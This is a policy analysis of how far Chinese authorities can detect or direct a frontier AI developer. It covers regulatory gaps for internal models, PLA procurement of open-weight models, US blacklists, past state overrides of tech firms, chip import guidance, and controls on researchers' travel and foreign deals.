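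The exemption mattered little when companies made money from a model only by releasing it, but it matters much more if the most valuable use of a model is to build the next one. Suppose a developer has a model that can do most of its research staff's work. It could keep that model for its own researchers and register a weaker one for the public. The CAC would check the weaker model's answers on subjects such as Taiwan and issue a registration number, without testing the stronger one. If the stronger model let the developer work at twice its rivals' pace, the developer would gain about half a year on them in six months, without having to register that model.

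The CAC therefore has close to a veto over chatbot releases in China, but companies decide how to use their models internally. Officials could still demand an internal model under the intelligence and data laws, but they would first have to learn about it from someone else.

A company that kept its best model secret would also lose sales from it, and might frustrate investors and engineers, who tend to want to see results. Chinese developers have so far released strong models quickly, partly to attract users and staff. A founder who held one back for long would need a lot of money and computing power, and a good deal of trust from everyone who knew about it. DeepSeek is probably better placed to do this than most, because it has had large funding rounds and its investors have almost no votes.

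The main rules of 2025 and 2026 have not closed the gap. The content standard defines generative AI services as services "to the public". In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued measures on human-like AI companions that cover the "entire lifecycle". GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) lists the stages as the deployment, operation, upgrading and termination of a service. A model that helps a company's own researchers is also not a companion service. A revised Cybersecurity Law came into force in January 2026, and Merits & Tree's January issue describes it as a foundation for governing AI. The law's article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening the monitoring of risks, but does not require developers to report their models.

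If China requires developers to report training runs above a certain size, it will most likely do so in a general AI law. Officials would then learn about a powerful model before the public could use it, and perhaps before the company itself knew how good the model was. The government put off its plans for a general AI law after ChatGPT appeared, when catching up mattered more, but in July 2026 the planning agency, the NDRC, said it was speeding up the legislation.

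## Procurement records and military-civil fusion

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can learn about civilian AI without the CAC's registers because it buys AI itself. It publishes many of its requests and contract awards so that civilian companies will bid. These notices are the best public evidence of dealings between China's AI industry and the PLA, although they reveal far more about what the PLA buys than about whom it controls.

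### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian firms and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its history from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Under Xi, the main aim is to bring civilian technology into the armed forces.

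In 2017 the Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee the policy. Two other bodies handle much of the everyday work. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission manages weapons purchases, and a civilian agency for the defence industry licenses the companies that make the weapons. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for reasons that are unclear, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals are the same.

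The simplest way for a private firm to enter the military market is to bid on a public tender. Regular suppliers register with the military, which can bring subsidies and prestige. They also need a security clearance for secret work and a licence to make certain weapons. A firm can instead subcontract, selling parts or software to a state arms maker that holds the contract with the army. Other firms set up joint laboratories or sign research agreements with defence institutions.

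The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is close to what Beijing hopes for. A former fighter-aircraft designer from a state company founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested. It sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone that has since flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a private company selling the army a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder came from the defence industry, while a company like Alibaba has civilian customers around the world and could lose some of them by doing military work.

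### What the army buys

McFaul and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
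| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Newer private suppliers | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Private suppliers won nearly half of the contracts in the table but only about a quarter of the money, while state firms won about a quarter of the contracts and 63% of the money. Both shares of contracts depend on a count for state firms that is estimated from the study's averages. The organisations with the most contracts were mostly long-standing partners of the army. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 and the state electronics group CETC won 90.

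The study counts suppliers as private if they do not describe themselves as state-owned. Moonshot would probably qualify, even though government bodies hold indirect stakes in it. The "AI-related" label also covers drones, virtual reality and data processing, so the totals are a poor measure of demand for language models.

The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile mostly make drones, simulators and image-analysis software. iFlytek Digital, a speech and translation company with 20 contracts, is the closest to a model developer. Executives of the larger AI company iFlytek took it over in 2021. Only five of the 331 suppliers with a known headquarters are in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Tsinghua has ties to Zhipu, but these contracts are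 the university's and are not evidence about the company.

The sums are also small by the standards of frontier AI. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, and DeepSeek alone raised about 30 times as much in its October 2026 funding round. Contracts of this size could not buy the army much influence over a company that can raise that much elsewhere.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), reviewed more than 9,000 of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years. The army wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, tools to find American ships and submarines, and systems to make and detect deepfakes. One request described an environment in which several "large foundation models" would work together on video, speech, text and code.

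Most of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the army was experimenting and trying to reach companies it had not worked with before, because the state arms groups had struggled with this kind of technology. Six-month prototype contracts are a reasonable way to find new suppliers, but they are poorly suited to directing a laboratory's research.

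Both datasets end in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so they mostly miss the army's interest in today's Chinese models.

### Using, buying and directing

Americans debating Chinese AI and the army often conflate three relationships. The army can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, buy a product or service from the developer, or direct the developer's research.

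An army can download a company's published weights, buy from the company, or direct its work, and these have very different consequences for an AI lead. An army that downloads the weights gets only what everyone else can get, including the American armed forces. As a customer, it might get early access or a special version, but the company still decides what to build next. The army would gain some of the decision rights that make up a lead, such as where the computing power goes, only if it directed the company.

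Most of the newer evidence concerns the first relationship. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of it, the committees found these military notices:

| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation |
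| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range, where personnel practise attacks on computer systems |

The last of these is the most alarming because the model was meant to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". But the notice describes what the army wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a real operation that used DeepSeek.

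None of these notices, as IANS describes them, shows that the developer took part. A contractor could win the tender, download the weights and install them on the army's servers without telling the developer. The same House inquiry found American companies using Chinese models in much the same way. Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

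The Chinese military also uses American AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train AI for defence. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) judged that the military's generative AI very likely drew on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tsinghua and Alibaba Cloud, as well as Meta and OpenAI. Since that list includes Meta, military use of a model does not prove that its developer works for the army.

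The same assessment suggests that defence research institutes do the specialised work. In December 2024 a state-owned institute applied for a patent on training a military model with data from satellite images, intercepted signals and human sources. If a capable model has open weights, such an institute can adapt it without sharing secret data with the company that made the model.

The public evidence on the three most discussed companies can be sorted like this:

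| Company | Army uses its models | Company sells to the army | Army directs its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several notices seek its models | Not shown by the notices | No public evidence |
| Alibaba | Several notices seek Qwen | Not shown by the notices; the Pentagon lists it as a military company | No public evidence |
| Zhipu | One notice seeks GLM | Possible, given reported visits by military personnel | Possible, but nothing public about what the visitors discussed |

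American officials have also accused DeepSeek and Alibaba of helping the army directly, but have not published evidence that outsiders can check. The developers may well have made sales as a result of some of the notices. A military unit that wants DeepSeek on a closed network might prefer to hire people who know the model, and Alibaba sells this sort of service to businesses. The notices don't show whether they did, because they name the model and not the eventual supplier.

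### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

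In American intelligence writing, moderate confidence usually means that a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The contents page of the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee has posted, gives the same page number for the Zhipu annex and another annex, so the public case is at most a page long. There is also a classified annex, which may contain more.

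The bureau had an obvious reason to be interested. According to the report's foreword, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. NIST, the US standards institute, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

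However, using weights that anyone can download does not require a visit to the company. If the committees are right about who visited, these visitors presumably wanted something from Zhipu's staff, perhaps technical help with GLM, a look at an unreleased model, or a sales demonstration. They could also have come to give instructions, and the bureau, as an intelligence body, could have cited the National Intelligence Law's duty to assist. Repeated visits fit all of these explanations.

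The committees' two Republican chairmen were also arguing for Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and they asserted in their foreword that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Their advocacy is a reason to read the annex carefully but not to dismiss it, because it is still the most specific public allegation of contact between the army and an independent frontier developer. The visits might help officials learn of a lead even if no contract followed, because a military specialist who talks regularly to Zhipu's engineers is better placed to hear about an unreleased model than a regulator who tests its chatbot.

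### The Pentagon's list

The US government keeps several lists of Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to those on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu has been on that list since January 2025, when the department said that the company's AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military. WireScreen found that in February 2025 Zhipu was the only one of the five independents on a US restriction list.

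The Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the Section 1260H list after the law that requires it, mainly affects the department's own purchases. Tencent was added in January 2025. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites reports that Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in October 2025 that Alibaba and Baidu should be on the list too. The department posted an updated list in February 2026 and quickly withdrew it, then published a new version on 8 June. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new version names 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu.

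Both companies objected immediately, according to *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Alibaba said it was neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and promised legal action. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless" and said it would use every available option to get off the list. In the statements as reported, neither company said whether the army uses its models or buys its services.

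The listing bars the Defense Department from contracting with these companies starting at the end of June 2026, and from buying their products through third parties starting in 2027. It imposes no formal sanctions, but *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that companies feared it could lead to tougher measures.

The list is hard to use as evidence. The law covers companies that the army owns or controls, and also those that contribute to military-civil fusion. The second category is broad enough that a company can qualify through its links to government research programmes without selling anything to the army. The label therefore doesn't show which of the three relationships Alibaba or Baidu has with the military, if any. The February withdrawal also suggests that politics affects when companies appear on the list. The memory-chip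 makers CXMT and YMTC were missing from the February version but back on the June one.

### How deep the involvement goes

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* states that there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. It contrasts this with the United States, where the Pentagon and intelligence agencies use models from American labs, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

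The essay appeared five months before the House report, and its claim holds up reasonably well for DeepSeek and Alibaba. The notices show that the army wants their models, which falls well short of deep involvement by the companies. Zhipu is now a harder case, because several visits by people from a cyber espionage unit suggest some connection. The purpose of that connection is unknown, however, and it doesn't amount to deep involvement either.

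The contrast with the United States is less convincing because the two countries disclose such different amounts of information. Anthropic fought publicly with the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military could use its models. A Chinese developer could hardly make a similar disagreement public, and one that had placed engineers inside a military unit would almost certainly have to keep it secret. *The Cairo Review* itself expects Beijing to want private labs to cooperate with state priorities.

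### What the open records miss

The CSET studies exclude classified documents, so they almost certainly understate what the army buys. McFaul and colleagues are also missing a set of notices from January to April 2023, and about a quarter of the notices they have list no price. They left out medical projects, though the July 2026 notice suggests that medicine is one use the army has for language models.

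Public tenders can also lead to contracts that outsiders never see. A company that does well on a small public project may later receive private invitations to bid, or a contract without competition. The notices therefore tend to record the start of a company's relationship with the army and may omit the more valuable contracts that follow. They also leave out subcontractors. If a state electronics group wins a contract for a command system and pays an AI developer to supply the model, the award notice names only the state group.

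Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online. For that reason, and because the documents are sensitive, they quote the requests without citing them individually, and other researchers have to ask the team for the sources. The House committees found notices from as late as July 2026, so the army has not stopped publishing altogether. But it can choose which notices to keep public, and a fall in public notices could mean more secrecy instead of less buying.

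These gaps matter most for the question of whether the party-state directs laboratories' research. Buyers would naturally use a public notice to request a server that can run Qwen, but an order to a laboratory to change its research would never appear in one. The absence of such orders from the procurement records is therefore very weak evidence that none have been given.

The companies' decisions to release their models are better evidence. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published weights that foreign armies can download, including those of the Zhipu model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. If the PLA were directing these companies' research to gain an advantage over the United States, it would presumably want to keep such a model to itself. This argument applies only to the models they have released, and the PLA would have much more reason to intervene if a model were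 clearly ahead of American ones.

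## Cases in which officials overruled technology companies

An order to change a laboratory's research might never become public. But since 2020 officials have overruled several large technology companies openly enough for outsiders to work out what they ordered and how long it took.

| Case | What the company wanted | What officials ordered | Instrument | Time from trigger to effect | Did it comply? |
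|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, 2020 | To sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong | No listing | Suspension by the stock exchange | 10 days from a critical speech | Yes |
| Alibaba, 2020–21 | To keep merchants off rival sites | An end to the practice and a fine | Antitrust case | 107 days from the start of the case | Yes |
| Didi, 2021–22 | To list in New York and keep growing | No new users, then a fine | Cybersecurity review | 2 days from the listing; 384 more to the fine | Yes, after reportedly ignoring a warning |
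| Buyers of Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | The best foreign chips they could get | Avoid some chips, ration others | Private guidance and import approvals | Weeks in 2025; a seven-month hold in 2026 | Partly |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | To train its next model on time | Use Huawei chips | Encouragement | About two years, if current plans hold | It tried, then went back to Nvidia |

The dates and sums for Ant, Alibaba and Didi come from announcements by regulators, the Shanghai exchange and the companies. Accounts of the chip cases rely largely on unnamed sources, so their dates are less precise.

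### Ant

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma controlled, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a first share sale. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai criticizing China's financial regulation and accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing there the next day, and Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing.

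The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing after the speech. Regulators also had a legitimate reason to intervene. Ant arranged a huge number of loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, and draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of their joint loans with banks. If officials had already been worried about this for months, they took longer than ten days to act. But the securities regulator had cleared the listing in October, so the reversal was still very fast.

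Changing who controlled Ant took much longer. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ma offered at the November meeting to let the state have any of Ant's platforms that the country needed. Officials instead put Ant through a restructuring. In January 2023, 26 months after the halt, the company announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from over 50% to about 6%, and no state body took over the votes he gave up.

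### Alibaba and Didi

Alibaba had been pressing merchants to sell on its sites and stay off its competitors'. The market regulator opened a case on 24 December 2020 and announced a fine of 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) on 10 April 2021. It set the fine at 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China:

0.04 × 455.712 billion = 18.228 billion yuan

The law allowed a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's sales. Alibaba did not contest the decision and agreed to report on its compliance for three years. The case took 107 days, which is quick for an antitrust case, but the regulator found that Alibaba had been restricting merchants from selling on rival platforms since 2015, more than five years before the government stopped it.

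Didi, the largest Chinese ride-hailing company, seems to have disregarded officials at first. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had suggested that Didi postpone its American listing and check the security of its data. Didi listed in New York anyway on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and barred it from registering new users. On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the Didi app.

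Existing customers could still book rides, so the state had stopped Didi's growth without closing it. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, more than 18 months after the ban.

At least once, a company under Chinese jurisdiction could apparently treat an informal suggestion from officials as optional. Officials then replaced the suggestion with a standing rule. Since February 2022, any platform with personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. An AI founder might also succeed in ignoring a hint about releasing a model, but the next founder would probably face a formal requirement.

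### Guidance on Nvidia chips

Officials have been trying to move AI companies off American chips even though the companies badly wanted them. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report by the German research institute MERICS, Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips, at lower prices. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to comply with American export rules.

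The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed course in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had gone further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips, and they reportedly told suppliers to stop work. Officials published no rule, and the companies had no decision to appeal.

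China found the H200, a much stronger chip, harder to refuse. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, but China kept it out at first. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy limited numbers, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Demand for computing power helped change officials' minds. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw the change as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

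Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which relays a Financial Times report, adds that American licences allowed these companies up to 100,000 each. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. If the same ceiling applied to all of them, the licences covered up to a million chips, and Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth of that. The Chinese government had come to restrict H200 imports more tightly than American licensing did.

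Companies need approval from the planning agency, the NDRC, for each chip purchase, and must explain how many chips they want and why. Officials may learn more about a coming breakthrough from these applications than from the CAC's content tests, because a very large training run needs many chips. A company could still give a routine reason for an order meant for such a run, and would not have to mention computers it rents abroad.

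### How much the companies carried on

By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Small quantities were reaching the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing's limits had made the chips scarce and roughly tripled the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

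The companies also looked for other Nvidia products. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which are made for workstations but comply with American rules. A year earlier the CAC had told companies to drop a similar product. The size of the orders is a poor measure of defiance, because Nvidia warned partners that they might receive only 5–10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for too much. Officials may also have relaxed their view of such cards.

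The other way around the limits is to rent chips from foreign cloud providers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Nvidia telling these providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which suggests that Chinese customers are common. Officials had themselves told companies that they could use H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, so renting doesn't seem to be disobedience to Beijing. Officials seem to care more about protecting Huawei's home market than about stopping laboratories from using American chips. The practical obstacle in Hong Kong was a shortage of electricity and suitable data centres.

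Since then the American side has done more to change the companies' plans. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped. On 2 December AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers because of new American restrictions. Beijing had wanted such a shift since at least summer 2025, so an observer who saw only the new budgets might credit Chinese officials with a change that the US government largely caused.

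### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Of these cases, the reported push for DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips comes closest to officials directing AI research. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors after it released its R1 model in January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to use Ascend for inference (running a finished model). R1's planned successor, R2, missed its expected launch in May.

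MERICS gives a technical reason to believe this account. Huawei's chips crashed at random without recovering, and its software was immature enough that developers hesitated to move their models to it. DeepSeek had judged the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best AI chip, inadequate for training. A training run uses thousands of chips at once for weeks, so frequent crashes do far more harm in training than when a chip is used to answer a single user's question.

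DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in spring 2026, about a year after R2 was expected, with smaller updates in between. The Huawei attempt probably caused some of that delay, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The Financial Times's sources also blamed slow data labelling, and American export controls limited the supply of Nvidia chips.

In June 2026 a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less computing than building one. Feng (2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

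DeepSeek now plans to switch fully to Huawei chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes Huawei's newer chip as the core hardware for the next model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to STAR Market Daily's industry sources. If the plan works, DeepSeek will have done what officials reportedly asked, about two years late.

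DeepSeek may eventually train on Huawei chips for its own reasons rather than because officials asked it to. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future processors, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Nvidia servers are scarce and expensive, so a founder might make the same choice without any official pressure. The choice would also give DeepSeek some influence over a supplier that Beijing needs to succeed.

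### When officials retreated

Officials have backed down when their orders became too expensive. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes how, after about two years, Beijing wound down the campaign that had hit Ant and Didi. In Laura He's CNN analysis, *China still wants to control Big Tech. It’s just pulling different strings*, the investor Brock Silvers calls the retreat "a concession to economic reality". Silvers does not think the leadership had given up on controlling the companies, and Laura He treats special management shares as a gentler form of control that followed the crackdown.

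The officials' retreat mostly spared companies from new penalties and restored only some of what they had lost. Didi could grow again, but it had lost its American listing, and Ma did not regain control of Ant.

Officials reversed course more quickly on online gaming. On 22 December 2023 the gaming regulator published draft rules to curb players' spending, including a ban on rewards for logging in every day. Tencent's shares fell about 12% that day, and shares in its rival NetEase fell about a quarter. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website 32 days later. Tencent did not have to refuse to comply, because investors' reaction made the cost of the rules obvious before they took effect.

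The H200 decision in July 2026 was a similar partial retreat, prompted by a shortage of computing power rather than a falling share price. An AI company with a decisive lead might have even more protection, since damaging it would hurt China's best chance of staying ahead. But officials would also have more reason to want control of it, and the cases can't show which motive would be stronger.

### Cases nobody hears about

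These six companies or groups of companies are a small sample, and not a random one. The cases are known because a listing collapsed, a regulator announced a fine or somebody spoke to a journalist. If a founder drops a plan after a telephone call from an official, or ignores the call and the official lets the matter go, there is usually nothing to report. Didi's reported disregard for the CAC's advice became news only because the CAC punished the company afterwards.

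Public clashes can be a misleading guide to how often companies obey officials, as an invented example shows. Suppose officials make 100 requests. Companies quietly obey 80 and quietly refuse 15, and the other five become public clashes, which the state wins. Companies have obeyed 85% of the requests, but an observer sees the state win five times out of five. If companies had quietly obeyed only 40 and quietly refused 55, they would have obeyed 45% of the requests, and the observer would have seen the same five wins.

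Officials also choose which disputes to make public. They have little reason to start a dispute they might lose, or to announce one they have lost, so the Ant and Didi cases probably make the state look more effective than it usually is. But companies that always obey never appear in the record, and there may be many of them. The chip cases are useful partly because journalists learned about private guidance while it was still in dispute. They show a more mixed pattern of obedience, bargaining and delay.

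### Stopping a company and directing it

Officials acted fastest when they were stopping something. Ant's listing had a public date and needed an exchange that answered to the securities regulator. Didi needed app stores, and buyers of H200 chips needed import approval. Officials did not have to understand how Ant scored borrowers or how Didi matched drivers with passengers. Beijing's veto of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus was similar. An order not to publish a model's weights would be too, if officials gave it before the company uploaded them.

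To direct research, officials would have to choose between experiments whose results nobody knows yet, and judge whether researchers had really tried when one failed. When DeepSeek reported that it could not train on Ascend chips, an official would have had trouble telling whether the chips were inadequate or the company was reluctant to use them. The state can hire people who can tell, but the training run failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand. A government may need years to make a worse chip good enough, even if it can ban the better one in a day.

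Officials who can block a company's plans can also direct the company, by withholding something it needs until it accepts their terms. The best example is Ant, where this took 26 months. An AI developer with a growing lead could be far ahead by then. But officials had little reason to hurry with Ant, because the company could only wait once they had stopped its listing. A developer using a powerful model inside its own laboratory would need no listing or launch permit, so officials would have to threaten something it used every day, such as its chips or electricity, or threaten to detain its founder.

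## Controls on researchers, foreign deals and model weights leaving China

A founder under pressure in China might try to leave the country, sell the company to a foreign buyer or copy the model to servers abroad. Since early 2025 officials have made all three harder, starting with informal controls on people and investors. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed formal controls on technology, with numerical thresholds for AI models.

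### Passports and travel

By the end of February 2025, Chinese officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials feared that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that the US government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request. The advice was not a ban, but executives understood that they should visit the United States and its allies only when necessary.

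In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, insiders said that employees working on the company's AI models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel freely. DeepSeek had about 130 employees, and it is unclear how many were affected.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that similar controls were spreading to other private firms, reportedly including Alibaba. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, companies were asking senior researchers to surrender their passports, so the researchers needed approval to travel abroad. The official reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web expects the controls to reach several thousand researchers and to become harder to enforce as that number grows.

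All three reports rest on unnamed sources. The 2025 travel advice came from officials, but nobody has established whether officials or DeepSeek's own managers ordered the collection of passports there. In the 2026 report, the demand sometimes appeared as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The official reason doesn't show who gave the order, because commercial secrets belong to the company and state secrets to the state. DeepSeek also had its own motive to keep engineers away from foreign recruiters, so it may have complied readily if officials did ask for the passports.

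The security authorities could already impose exit bans under the Counter-Espionage Law. When an employer keeps researchers' passports, no official has to invoke that law or sign anything, so it is unclear whom a researcher would challenge. The Next Web calls the practice an informal exit ban without judicial review.

These controls make it harder for a foreign company to rebuild a Chinese model by hiring the people who made it. They also keep the researchers where officials can question them. But a researcher without a passport can still move to another Chinese company, and officials don't learn anything about an unreleased model by holding its developers' passports. The controls also hurt Chinese AI research, which has gained a lot from international collaboration, and some Chinese researchers now abroad may decide not to return.

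### American money and the sale of Manus

Controls on capital began at about the same time. In March 2025, officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening potential investors before letting them meet the company's management, according to The Decoder. This was more than a year before DeepSeek took any outside money.

The Next Web reports that in late April 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, and several other agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American capital in upcoming funding rounds unless they got clearance first. This gave officials a veto over American investment. Officials may also learn of funding plans earlier, because a company that wants an exception has to ask. The guidance pushes companies towards domestic investors, many of them state-owned, although DeepSeek's share structure shows that a founder in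 a strong position can take state money without giving up many votes.

The clearest case of a blocked foreign deal is Manus, a company whose AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) drew wide attention in spring 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (Rong, 2026), reports that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, the article adds, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build its technology into products such as the Meta AI assistant.

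Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was again operating independently.

The move to Singapore therefore didn't put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Officials also reportedly limited the founders' travel during the review, which would help explain why a company headquartered abroad complied. Officials moved more slowly than they had against Ant's share sale. The ban came about four months after Meta's announcement, and Manus declared the deal over about four months after that. Engineers on both sides could have learned a good deal from one another in those eight months, which no regulator can reverse.

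The veto also gave officials less than a takeover would have. They blocked a buyer, but nothing in Rong's account indicates that the state received Manus's technology or chose its next owner.

Beijing has since made general rules based on what it learned from the Manus case. A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes it as a way to control where Chinese AI companies move their people and shares, while the MOFCOM rules define which technologies are important enough to protect. Rong thinks China now puts "technological sovereignty" first.

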